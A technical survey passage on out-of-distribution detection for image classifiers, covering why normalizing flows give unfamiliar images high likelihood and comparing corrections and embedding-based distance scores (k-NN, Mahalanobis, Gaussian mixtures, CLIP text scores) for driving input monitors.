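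| Glow's training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, photographs of house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The reversal also occurred when Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities or on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and with two other model designs, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder. It lasted throughout training, and averaging five models did not remove it. But when Glow was trained on house numbers, it gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, as it should.

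To explain the asymmetry, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated $\log p$ by a quadratic function around the average image $x_0$. If the unfamiliar images $q$ and the familiar images $p^*$ have the same average, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

where the covariance matrices $\Sigma$ describe how much each set of images varies. For the restricted type of flow they analyzed, the curvature term $\nabla^2 \log p$ is negative, so the set that varies less gets the higher likelihood. SVHN has roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 and varies less in all three color channels. The approximation is crude, but it agrees with what happened when they faded images toward gray, which raised their likelihood. A uniform gray image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, far better than any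 photograph, while random noise scored 15.773. The density model therefore shares the preference for gray that pixel distance shows in the stripe example.

### How a flow predicts pixels from their neighbors

The variance argument describes the failure without showing what goes on inside the network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced it to the way flows process images. A flow turns an image $x$ into a code $z = f^{-1}(x)$ with as many numbers as the image has color values, using only reversible steps. The training procedure pushes the codes toward a standard Gaussian distribution, which is densest at zero. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

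$$p_X(x) = p_Z\left(f^{-1}(x)\right)\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first factor is the density of the code, and the second measures how much the flow stretches the space around the image. Without the second factor, a flow could get the highest possible score by shrinking every image to zero.

Glow and a related flow called RealNVP consist of many coupling layers. Each one splits its input into a part $x_{\text{id}}$ that it leaves alone and a part $x_{\text{change}}$ that it transforms:

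$$y_{\text{change}} = \left(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\right) \odot \exp\left(s(x_{\text{id}})\right)$$

A small network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ from the unchanged part alone. The layer's contribution to the log of the stretching factor is the sum of the values of $s$, so training favors large values. But a large $s$ also magnifies $y_{\text{change}}$, which moves the code away from zero and lowers its density. A large $s$ therefore raises the likelihood only if $x_{\text{change}} + t$ is close to zero, that is, if $-t$ is a good prediction of the pixels the small network did not receive.

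With a single layer and a single hidden pixel, a prediction error of $e$ contributes $-\tfrac{1}{2}e^2\exp(2s) + s$ to the log density, apart from a constant. The best scale is $\exp(s) = 1/|e|$, which makes the contribution $-\log|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Halving the error therefore adds one bit to the log density, regardless of what the image shows.

In the usual design, the two parts alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbors on all sides. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors in almost any picture, so a rule learned from shirts and shoes works equally well on digits. Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the predictions of a RealNVP trained on clothing and found that it also predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits accurately. The scale was largest in plain backgrounds, which explains why simple pictures get high likelihoods.

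Taking away neighboring pixels did not solve the problem. The team built a flow whose layers predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the second and third were almost perfect, even on digits, although a network trained on clothing could not work out half of a digit from the other half. They could do this because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. Narrowing the small networks inside the layers made this harder, and the flow then rated clothing as more likely than digits. But when trained on celebrity faces, the narrowed flow still rated house numbers as slightly more likely than faces.

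### What training likelihood leaves open

A better-trained flow might not do better, because the training objective doesn't determine which other images get high density. Kirichenko and colleagues proved this for any bounded density $p$, any finite training set and any finite set of unfamiliar images. For every number $c$, there is a density $p'$ that equals $p$ on every training image and is at least $c$ on every unfamiliar one.

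The proof constructs $p'$ by keeping $p$ unchanged inside a small ball around each training image and spreading the remaining probability evenly over tiny regions around the unfamiliar images. The balls are small enough that together they hold at most half of the total probability, so at least half is moved. The regions have a total volume of $1/(2c)$, so the density there is at least $\tfrac{1}{2} \div \tfrac{1}{2c} = c$. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so only the architecture and the training procedure can favor one over the other.

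The argument requires a finite training set, because with unlimited data, all the familiar images that $p'$ leaves out would lower its likelihood. In practice, no image collection comes close to covering the space of possible pixel values. Flows can also distinguish datasets. When the team added a penalty for giving house numbers a high likelihood, a flow trained on CIFAR-10 clearly separated the two sets. But it still gave celebrity faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images, so the penalty did not carry over to another kind of unfamiliar image.

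### The same kind of flow on embeddings

If the architecture favors pixel patterns, one remedy is to remove the pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained RealNVP on the resulting embeddings. These are the AUROC values for $-\log p(x)$ as the distance score:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Flow on pixels | Flow on embeddings |
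|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.9998 |

An embedding has 1,792 numbers, more than half the number of color values in the image, so a smaller input is unlikely to explain the improvement. The two flows also used different internal networks, which slightly weakens the comparison. Still, the change from 0.063 to 0.9999 for faces against house numbers is strong evidence that the input matters more than the density model.

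The exception is CIFAR-10 against SVHN, at 0.733, and the problem arises only when CIFAR-10 is the training set. The encoder must represent the two datasets differently, because the flow trained on SVHN embeddings separates them almost perfectly. A plausible explanation is that a density broad enough to cover CIFAR-10's ten varied classes also covers the region where SVHN's house numbers lie, much as it does with pixels. A good embedding can therefore leave part of the original problem unsolved.

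*Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (Srivastava, Jain and Thigle, 2022), a small follow-up, had less encouraging results. It trained RealNVP on a reduced version of ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-O, which contains classes missing from ImageNet. The plain pixel flow reached an AUROC of about 0.78. Penalizing the likelihood of some unfamiliar images lowered it to 0.74, and also changing how the layers split the image lowered it to 0.70. Training on embeddings collapsed after about 50 passes through the data. Computing power for tuning was limited, so these results mostly indicate that the remedies are fragile. Researchers have since fitted flows to the embeddings of vision foundation models.

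Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that likelihood is the best possible score if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over the input space. That assumption is far from true for pixels. Uniformly random pixels look like static, which likelihood detects perfectly, but real unfamiliar photographs are smooth and structured like the familiar ones. To test whether pixels were the obstacle, Järve and colleagues too moved the density model to embeddings, taken from a ResNet-18 classifier.

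### Likelihood ratios, complexity correction and typicality

Other researchers kept the pixels and tried to correct the score. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assumed that an image consists of a background part $x_B$ and an independent meaningful part $x_S$, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. They trained a second model, $p_0$, on copies of the training images in which they had replaced a random 10 to 20% or so of the pixel values. The noise destroys most of the objects but leaves the general statistics of the background. If both models describe backgrounds equally well, the background terms cancel in the ratio:

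$$\log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} \approx \log p(x_S) - \log p_0(x_S)$$

A low ratio marks an image as unfamiliar. With a version of PixelCNN, AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The amount of noise was chosen using a third set of images treated as unfamiliar, so the method used some information beyond the familiar images. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) reports slightly lower values from a reimplementation, possibly because the original used a more complex network. The gain was smaller when the unfamiliar classes were closely related to the familiar ones. On DNA from newly discovered bacteria, AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755.

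Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, corrected for simplicity more directly. They compressed each image with a standard lossless program and subtracted the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits per dimension, from the negative log-likelihood:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Here $\log_2 p(x)$ is also per dimension. A simple image takes few bits under both terms, so simplicity no longer gives it an advantage. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC for SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of different classes, it rose only from 0.582 to 0.736. With PixelCNN++, AUROC for CIFAR-100 stayed near chance, at 0.535. Even the 0.736 overstates Glow's performance, because the familiar images in this test were the model's own training images. Fresh CIFAR-10 images already got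 0.618 against them, where 0.5 would be correct. CIFAR-100 is more relevant to a driving system than SVHN, which contains house numbers, because an unfamiliar road user such as an electric scooter rider can look much like a pedestrian.

A third repair changes which likelihoods count as suspicious. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, start from a fact about Gaussian distributions in $d$ dimensions. The density is highest at the center, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it, because there is so little room near the center. With 3,072 dimensions, that distance is about 55 standard deviations. If the center is the uniform gray image, gray is the likeliest single image and yet practically never turns up as a sample. An image can therefore be suspicious because its likelihood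 is too high. For a batch of $M$ images, their test statistic is

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. Glow's averages for CIFAR-10 illustrate how it works. The training images average 3.386 bits per dimension, so the test images are off by 0.078 and the house numbers by 0.997. A one-sided score ranks the house numbers as most familiar, but this test flags them.

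The test cannot flag images of average likelihood, and such images are easy to make. Noise scores 15.8 and plain gray scores 0.6, so an image faded gradually from noise to gray must at some point score the average, 3.4. At that point it is faint noise, which the test would accept. The test also works best on batches, but a car has to judge each frame as it arrives. Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely come in batches that are all familiar or all unfamiliar.

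Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, compared all three repairs on flows trained on CIFAR-10. Their typicality test checks whether the length of each image's code $z$ is close to $\sqrt{d}$. The last row shows their own method, which feeds code density and compressed size as separate variables into a simple density model.

| AUROC, CIFAR-10 as familiar | SVHN | CelebA | Tiny ImageNet | Bedrooms |
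|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality of the code | 0.479 | 0.895 | 0.846 | 0.908 |
| Complexity correction | 0.941 | 0.528 | 0.360 | 0.543 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.542 | 0.657 | 0.383 | 0.346 |
| Two variables (ResFlow) | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.935 | 0.940 |

Each of the older repairs fails on at least one dataset. Osada and colleagues explain the typicality failure as a coincidence. Flows place unfamiliar images far from the center and simple images close to it, and for house numbers the two effects combine to put them at a distance of almost exactly $\sqrt{d}$. The likelihood ratio did much worse than in the original experiments, which used a different type of model. With house numbers as the familiar images, plain likelihood separated CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but the complexity correction scored only 0.081 and the likelihood ratio 0.015.

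The two-variable method does well, but distinguishing one dataset from another is easier than recognizing a new class, because datasets also differ in framing, resolution and processing. Osada and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the method detects new kinds of objects.

### Scores from diffusion models

Since then, much of this research has moved to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate new ones by starting from pure noise. With these models, researchers can compute a different distance score by adding noise to an image, having the model remove it, and measuring how far the result is from the original. The model was trained only on familiar images, so it should restore those better. Some diffusion models also allow exact likelihoods to be computed, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025)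 notes that these have the same limits as earlier likelihood scores.

Restoration error turns out to have a similar weakness. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, proved that for an ideal model the average error on unfamiliar images minus the average error on familiar ones equals

$$(U_q - U_p) + \mathbb{E}\left\|D_p(x_t) - D_q(x_t)\right\|^2$$

$U_q$ is the error that would remain on the unfamiliar images if the model had been built for them, and $U_p$ is the equivalent for the familiar ones. The second term is the error added by using a model built for familiar images on unfamiliar ones. It averages the squared differences between how two ideal models, $D_p$ built for familiar images and $D_q$ built for unfamiliar ones, restore the same noisy unfamiliar image $x_t$, so it is never negative. Suppose familiar photographs leave an error of 5, plain unfamiliar pictures would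 leave 2 with their own model, and using the wrong model adds 1. The unfamiliar pictures then have an error of 3, which makes them look more familiar than the familiar photographs. Better training can't remove this effect, because the model in the proof is already ideal.

Recent methods therefore use other signals from the same network. *EigenScore* (2025) measures how uncertain the model is about the clean image behind a noisy one. *SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) combines the size and curvature of the score function, the gradient of the log density that a diffusion model learns. It then checks how common the result is among familiar images, instead of flagging only high or only low values, which is close to the idea of typicality. Its simplest form needs about one pass through the model, while earlier methods needed many.

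Javid and colleagues nudge the noisy image in random directions and measure how much the network's intermediate features change. They add this sensitivity to the restoration error, with a weight chosen from familiar images alone. Over 12 pairs of datasets, average AUROC was about 6 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method, and the program ran more than 30 times as fast as *EigenScore*. They also report the best results so far on pairs of similar datasets. The improvement came from features inside the network, which fits the evidence that flows improved most when embeddings replaced pixels.

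### Low-level statistics and sensor faults

A score that responds to noise and smoothness is useful for detecting camera faults, because a failing sensor's output can resemble random noise and a covered lens can produce something close to a single flat color. In the experiments by Serrà and colleagues, plain likelihood separated random noise from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 1.000. For flat images the AUROC was only 0.024, because the model assigned them too high a likelihood, but it rose to 1.000 after the complexity correction. A two-sided limit on likelihood should also detect both faults.

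A generative model may not be necessary. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was stronger than −0.9, and Serrà and colleagues note that compressed size alone would give nearly the same results. An engineer could record the usual range of file sizes from a camera and raise an alarm outside it, with almost no extra computation. The range would have to depend on the conditions, since an ordinary road at night is also dark and smooth. Dario and colleagues' runway monitor works on the same principle, using brightness and similar statistics. None of these checks would flag an image of a dog on a well-lit street, because its brightness, noise and file size are all ordinary.

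## How distances in learned features are computed

Developers compute nearly all distance scores on embeddings the same way. They choose an encoder, leave its weights fixed and run every training image through it once. They then store either all the embeddings or only a summary, such as the average. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the full collection a feature bank. In use, the encoder embeds each new image and a scoring rule compares the result with the stored data. To set the gate's threshold, developers usually score familiar images kept out of training and pick the value that accepts, say, 95% of them, which requires no unfamiliar images.

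An embedding of 1,024 numbers takes about 4 kilobytes, so a bank for 5,000 street images would take about 20 megabytes. The scoring rules differ in what they keep from the bank and what they assume about how the training embeddings are arranged. In the formulas below, $z$ is the embedding of a new image and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the embeddings of the training images.

### Cosine similarity and the average embedding

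The cosine similarity of two embeddings, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, depends on their directions but not on their lengths. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, use it partly because the training of models such as CLIP already relies on it. Their simplest rule averages the similarity over all training images:

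$$D_{\text{avg}}(z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(z, z_i)$$

This takes $n$ comparisons for each new image. A faster rule computes the mean embedding $\bar z$ once and then makes a single comparison:

$$D_{\text{mean}}(z) = 1 - \cos(z, \bar z)$$

If every embedding is first scaled to length 1, the two rules rank images identically. The average of the products $z \cdot z_i$ is then $z \cdot \bar z$, which equals $\|\bar z\|\cos(z, \bar z)$, and $\|\bar z\|$ is the same for every new image. Without the scaling, longer embeddings have more influence on the mean, so the rankings can differ. Keser and colleagues tested both rules with one DINO encoder on the same set of road hazards and got AUROC values of 0.79 and 0.72, which suggests that the embedding lengths varied.

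Both rules rely on the training embeddings pointing in roughly one direction. Suppose half of them come from daytime images and lie at (1, 0), and half come from night images and lie at (0, 1). Each training image then has an average similarity of 0.5 to the training embeddings. A new image halfway between the groups has a similarity of 0.71 to every training image, so a rule based on average similarity rates it as more familiar than any of them. Pixel distance favors uniform gray images for much the same reason.

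A one-class support vector machine, which Keser and colleagues also tested, learns a boundary instead of an average direction. It maps each embedding $z$ to a point $\phi(z)$ in a space with more dimensions, then finds the plane $w \cdot \phi(z) = \rho$ that is as far from the origin as possible while keeping most of the training data on one side. The distance score is $\rho - w \cdot \phi(z)$. The flat boundary in this space can correspond to a curved one around the original embeddings, so it can follow a more complicated shape. Developers have to choose in advance roughly how many training images may fall outside the boundary.

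### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbor

If the training embeddings form several groups, it makes more sense to compare a new image with the closest ones only. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all embeddings to length 1, sort the training embeddings by their distance from the new one, and use the $k$-th distance as the score:

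$$D_k(z) = \left\| \frac{z}{\|z\|} - \frac{z_{(k)}}{\|z_{(k)}\|} \right\|$$

With $k = 1$, a single odd or mislabelled training image could make a strange input look familiar, whereas a larger $k$ requires several training images near the input. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 1{,}000$ for ImageNet, which has about 1,000 training images per class.

Sun and colleagues found that scaling embeddings to unit length reduced FPR95 from about 99% to 38% in an ImageNet classifier. Familiar images tended to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, and long embeddings can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, if a training embedding has length 10, a familiar image with an embedding of length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 to it is at a distance of 10. An unfamiliar image with an embedding of length 2 and a cosine similarity of only 0.2 is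 at a distance of 9.8, so it appears slightly closer. After scaling, the distances are 1.00 for the familiar image and 1.26 for the unfamiliar one, which is the correct order.

The rule does not assume that the embeddings follow a particular distribution. A ball around the new embedding that just reaches the $k$-th neighbor contains $k$ of the $n$ training embeddings, so a small ball means a high density. Sun and colleagues proved that a threshold on the distance to the $k$-th neighbor is equivalent to a threshold on an estimated probability that the new embedding is familiar. Their proof assumes that unfamiliar embeddings are spread evenly over the region where familiar ones are rare, which may not be true of real images.

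The search took little time in practice. Running the ImageNet network alone took 7.04 milliseconds per image, and searching the whole training set raised this to 10.31. With a random 1% of the training images and $k$ reduced to 10, the search added no measurable time, and FPR95 was 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set (these figures are for an ordinarily trained classifier, not the one in the scaling test).

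Unusual training images can still distort the score. Liu and colleagues found that some training embeddings lie far from the center of the bank and closer to unfamiliar images than to most familiar ones. They therefore limit how far each number in an embedding can deviate from its average over the bank. They set the limit so that most training images fall within it, and move any value beyond the limit back to it. This improved nearest-neighbor detection of unfamiliar images that resembled the training data. It also makes the embeddings of rare but legitimate training images more typical of the bank, which could be a disadvantage if those images show situations that developers deliberately included.

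### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance weights every direction in the embedding equally, although training images may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the training embeddings have mean (0, 0), with variance 4 in the first number and 0.25 in the second. Two new images have embeddings (3, 0) and (0, 1.5).

| New embedding | Euclidean distance | Standard deviations from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
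|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 | 2.25 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 | 9 |

Euclidean distance places (3, 0) farther than (0, 1.5) from the training mean of (0, 0). The first number has a standard deviation of 2, so training images with values around 3 are fairly common. The second has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so if the data are normally distributed, a deviation of 1.5 or more occurs in about 0.3% of training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction, so it places (0, 1.5) farther from the mean.

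The numbers in a real embedding are also correlated, so the directions of large and small spread are tilted. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records both the spreads and the correlations, and the squared distance from a mean $\mu$ is

$$(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) = \sum_{d} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

The right-hand side uses new axes that follow the tilt, where $l_d$ is the deviation along axis $d$ and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the training data along it. In the example, $l_d^2/\lambda_d$ is $3^2/4 = 2.25$ along one axis and $1.5^2/0.25 = 9$ along the other.

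For a classifier, developers compute a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes together, by averaging the deviations of the training embeddings from their own class means. The score is the squared distance to the closest class:

$$D_{\text{M}}(z) = \min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The classes share one covariance matrix partly out of necessity. A covariance matrix for 1,024 numbers has 524,800 independent entries, and a class with 1,000 training images has too few to make its own matrix invertible. Sun and colleagues point out that even the shared matrix can be numerically difficult to invert. In their ImageNet test, the Mahalanobis score took 35.83 milliseconds per image, more than three times as long as the full neighbor search.

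The rule fits the data well only if the embeddings of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes have the same spread and correlations. Sun and colleagues tested whether their embeddings were normally distributed and rejected that hypothesis.

The original version used a weighted sum of distances from several layers of the classifier. Finding the best weights requires examples of unfamiliar images, and *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) cites evidence that this biases the detector toward the kind of unfamiliar image used for tuning. Most researchers now use only the layer just before the label scores.

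### Subtracting a background distance

The Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every direction, including directions unrelated to what makes an image unfamiliar. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. The unfamiliar images deviated clearly more than the familiar ones along the 120 directions with the largest variance. The other directions differed little between the two sets but together contributed much of the total distance.

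A rough calculation shows why this is harmful. Suppose one informative axis contributes 1 for a typical familiar image and 9 for an unfamiliar one, while 500 uninformative axes contribute an average of 1 each for both. If the embeddings are normally distributed, the sum over the 500 axes varies from image to image with a standard deviation of about 32, which mostly hides the useful difference of 8.

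The relative Mahalanobis distance removes the common part. It fits one more normal distribution, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all training embeddings regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$D_{\text{RM}}(z) = \min_c \left[(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\right] - (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

Along an axis where the classes do not differ, the two fitted distributions are almost the same, so subtraction cancels their contributions. The subtraction raised AUROC from 0.83 to 1.00 in a simulation with a single informative axis, and from 0.75 to 0.81 on the CIFAR pair. Apart from constants, it is equivalent to a likelihood ratio, which researchers had already applied to pixels by training a second model on noisy images.

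### Mahalanobis++ and the length of embeddings

Plain Mahalanobis distance works very well with some classifiers and badly with others. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give the example of SwinV2-B, which labels 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly. With this classifier, the distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of images from classes that ImageNet lacks. With a less accurate classifier, which labels 84.5% correctly, the FPR95 was only 31.3%.

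They traced the difference to the lengths of the embeddings. If a class followed a high-dimensional normal distribution, nearly all its embeddings would have about the same length, just as samples from a flow's Gaussian code lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the center. In SwinV2-B, lengths varied far more, both within classes and between them. As a result, short embeddings got low distance scores whether or not the images were familiar. Black images and other single-color pictures tend to produce short embeddings, so a detector could accept them.

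Mahalanobis++ changes one step. It divides every embedding by its length,

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

and computes the class means, the covariance matrix and the distance from the results. Vectors of length 1 lie on a sphere and so cannot be exactly normally distributed either, but Müller and Hein found them closer to normal than the originals, and the spreads of the different classes became more alike. For SwinV2-B, FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

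Müller and Hein repeated the comparison on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of unfamiliar images. Average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and the score improved for 41 of the 44 classifiers. Two of the three exceptions used a training recipe that already kept the lengths regular. They also ran 17 simple tests with synthetic images, counting a test as failed if FPR95 was 10% or more. Three classifiers failed 5, 10 and 14 of these tests with the plain distance, and none after scaling. The same scaling lowered average FPR95 for the relative distance from 41.8% to 38.9%.

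This is strong evidence for a change that requires one division per number, though the evidence comes from photographs that mostly show one main object, not from road scenes.

### Gaussian mixtures and flows

Class means require one label per image, which a street scene with cars, people and buildings does not have. A Gaussian mixture finds groups without labels. It describes the density of the training embeddings as a weighted sum of $K$ normal distributions, and the distance score is the negative logarithm of that density:

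$$D_{\text{GMM}}(z) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

The weights $\pi_k$ add up to 1, and each group has its own mean and covariance matrix. Expectation-maximization fits these parameters by repeating two steps. It first calculates how likely each training embedding is to belong to each group, then recomputes each group's weight, mean and covariance with those probabilities as weights. For the day and night images above, a two-group mixture would correctly give a low density to the point halfway between them.

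Keser and colleagues choose the number of groups, $K$, by trying a series of values and keeping the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion, $2m - 2\log L$, where $m$ is the number of fitted parameters and $L$ is the likelihood of the training data. An extra group lowers the criterion only if it increases $\log L$ by more than the number of parameters it adds.

| Rule | Numbers stored | For 5,000 images, embeddings of 1,024 numbers, and 10 classes or groups |
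|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the mean | $d$ | 1,024 |
| k-th nearest neighbor | $nd$ | 5.1 million |
| Mahalanobis | $Cd + d^2$ | 1.06 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | $(C+1)d + 2d^2$ | 2.1 million |
| Gaussian mixture | $K(d^2 + d + 1)$ | 10.5 million |

Here $d$ is the number of values in an embedding and $C$ is the number of classes. Covariance matrices are symmetric, so only about half the mixture's entries are independent. That still leaves about 5.2 million parameters to fit to 5.1 million numbers in the training data. With a driving dataset of this size, a mixture with full covariance matrices could overfit, and developers may have to restrict the matrices or shorten the embeddings. Müller and Hein report that attempts to add mixtures to already trained classifiers have so far not succeeded at the scale of ImageNet.

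A normalizing flow on embeddings makes no assumption about groups. It uses the same reversible network and the same density formula as a flow on pixels, with embeddings as its input:

$$D_{\text{flow}}(z) = -\log \mathcal{N}\left(g(z) \mid 0, I\right) - \log \left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right|$$

Here $g$ is the network that turns an embedding into its code. Keser and colleagues use RealNVP, whose coupling layers make the determinant easy to compute. A flow can describe shapes that a few ellipsoids can't fit, but it has to be trained, which means choosing an architecture and when to stop training. It is also still subject to Kirichenko and colleagues' proof that, for a finite training set, the training likelihood alone does not determine the density anywhere else. The other rules are less flexible, but their behavior far from the data is predictable. For example, the Mahalanobis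 score grows with the square of the distance.

### Comparison with the names of the classes

Models such as CLIP permit a score that uses no training images at all. Besides its image encoder, CLIP has a text encoder, which gives a caption an embedding similar to that of the matching image. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turn each class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog" and embed it. They then compare a new image with all the sentences. If $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the sentence for class $i$, the distance score is

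$$D_{\text{text}} = 1 - \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how strongly the formula responds to differences and is 1 in most of their experiments.

The fraction is the softmax formula, which gives poor warnings in an ordinary classifier. Ming and colleagues argue that it helps here because CLIP's similarities are all close together. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a familiar image similarities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, and an unfamiliar image 0.30, 0.28 and 0.27. The highest similarity is the same for both images, so it can't separate them. Softmax also uses the other two similarities, and gives distance scores of 0.63 and 0.66. The gap is small, but a threshold can work as long as unfamiliar images score higher than familiar ones. Ming and colleagues proved that with a high enough temperature, softmax accepts no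 more unfamiliar images than the highest similarity alone does, provided that unfamiliar images match the sentences about equally well.

Researchers call this approach zero-shot, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) defines as using no images of the known classes. It is convenient because a new task requires only a new list of names. But the score then measures distance from the list rather than from the training images, which makes it a version of the class-membership definition. If a classifier learned "pedestrian" only from daytime photographs, the formula does not account for that, and a pedestrian at night may still match the sentence well.

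With only the known classes for comparison, an image of something else still has to be divided among them. NegLabel, a method from 2024, adds a large set of "negative" words that describe other things. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, set out its formula, which in terms of distance is

$$D_{\text{neg}} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s_j^-/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s_j^-/\tau}}$$

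Here $s_j^-$ is the similarity between the image and the $j$-th of $M$ negative words. An image gets a high score if the negative words together match it better than the class names do. Unlike the other rules, this one also gives a rough description of the image, such as "scooter", from the best-matching word.

Choosing the words is the difficult part. NegLabel takes them from WordNet and keeps those whose text embeddings are far from those of the class names. Xu and colleagues show two ways this can go wrong. A single word can match a familiar image better than the correct class name does, as "Amauropelta" did for an image of a triceratops. Thousands of poor matches can also add up. If the class names contribute 60 to the sum and 10,000 unrelated words contribute 0.01 each, the words total 100 and the image gets a score of 0.63.

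Xu and colleagues blame the comparison of texts with texts, because CLIP was trained only to compare images with texts. Their method, InterNeg, computes the average image embedding $p_i$ of each known class from some training images. It keeps a word only if, for every class, the word is farther from $p_i$ than the class's own name is, and it prefers the words that exceed this minimum distance by the most. *TINS* (2026) chooses words the same way. *NegAS* (2026) instead gets its words from a language model and applies the method to object detection, with a ready-made list for the driving dataset BDD100K.

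Several current methods also keep learning while in use. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes AdaNeg as searching the inputs for images that are probably unfamiliar and building further comparisons from them. InterNeg converts images that it confidently rates as unfamiliar into extra negative text embeddings. These updates let a score adapt to the images the system receives. They are also a serious drawback in a safety system, because the same image could be accepted in the morning and rejected in the afternoon, depending on what the camera recorded in between. An assessor would have to test the updating procedure as well as the score.

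### The classifier's own layers or a separate encoder

All the rules except those based on text work with any encoder. Using the classifier's own embedding takalmost no extra computation, since the classifier already produces it. Like gradient similarity, distance in this embedding tends not to reflect differences that don't affect the label, but it can also miss important differences that the classifier fails to detect.

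In *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated car whose network estimates the distance to the obstacle ahead. The network had seen only cars as obstacles in training. When the obstacle was a cyclist, the car crashed into it in all 27 test runs. If a network like this has learned no features that respond to a bicycle, its embedding of a cyclist on a road may resemble its embedding of an empty road, and the distance from the training data computed from that embedding would be small.

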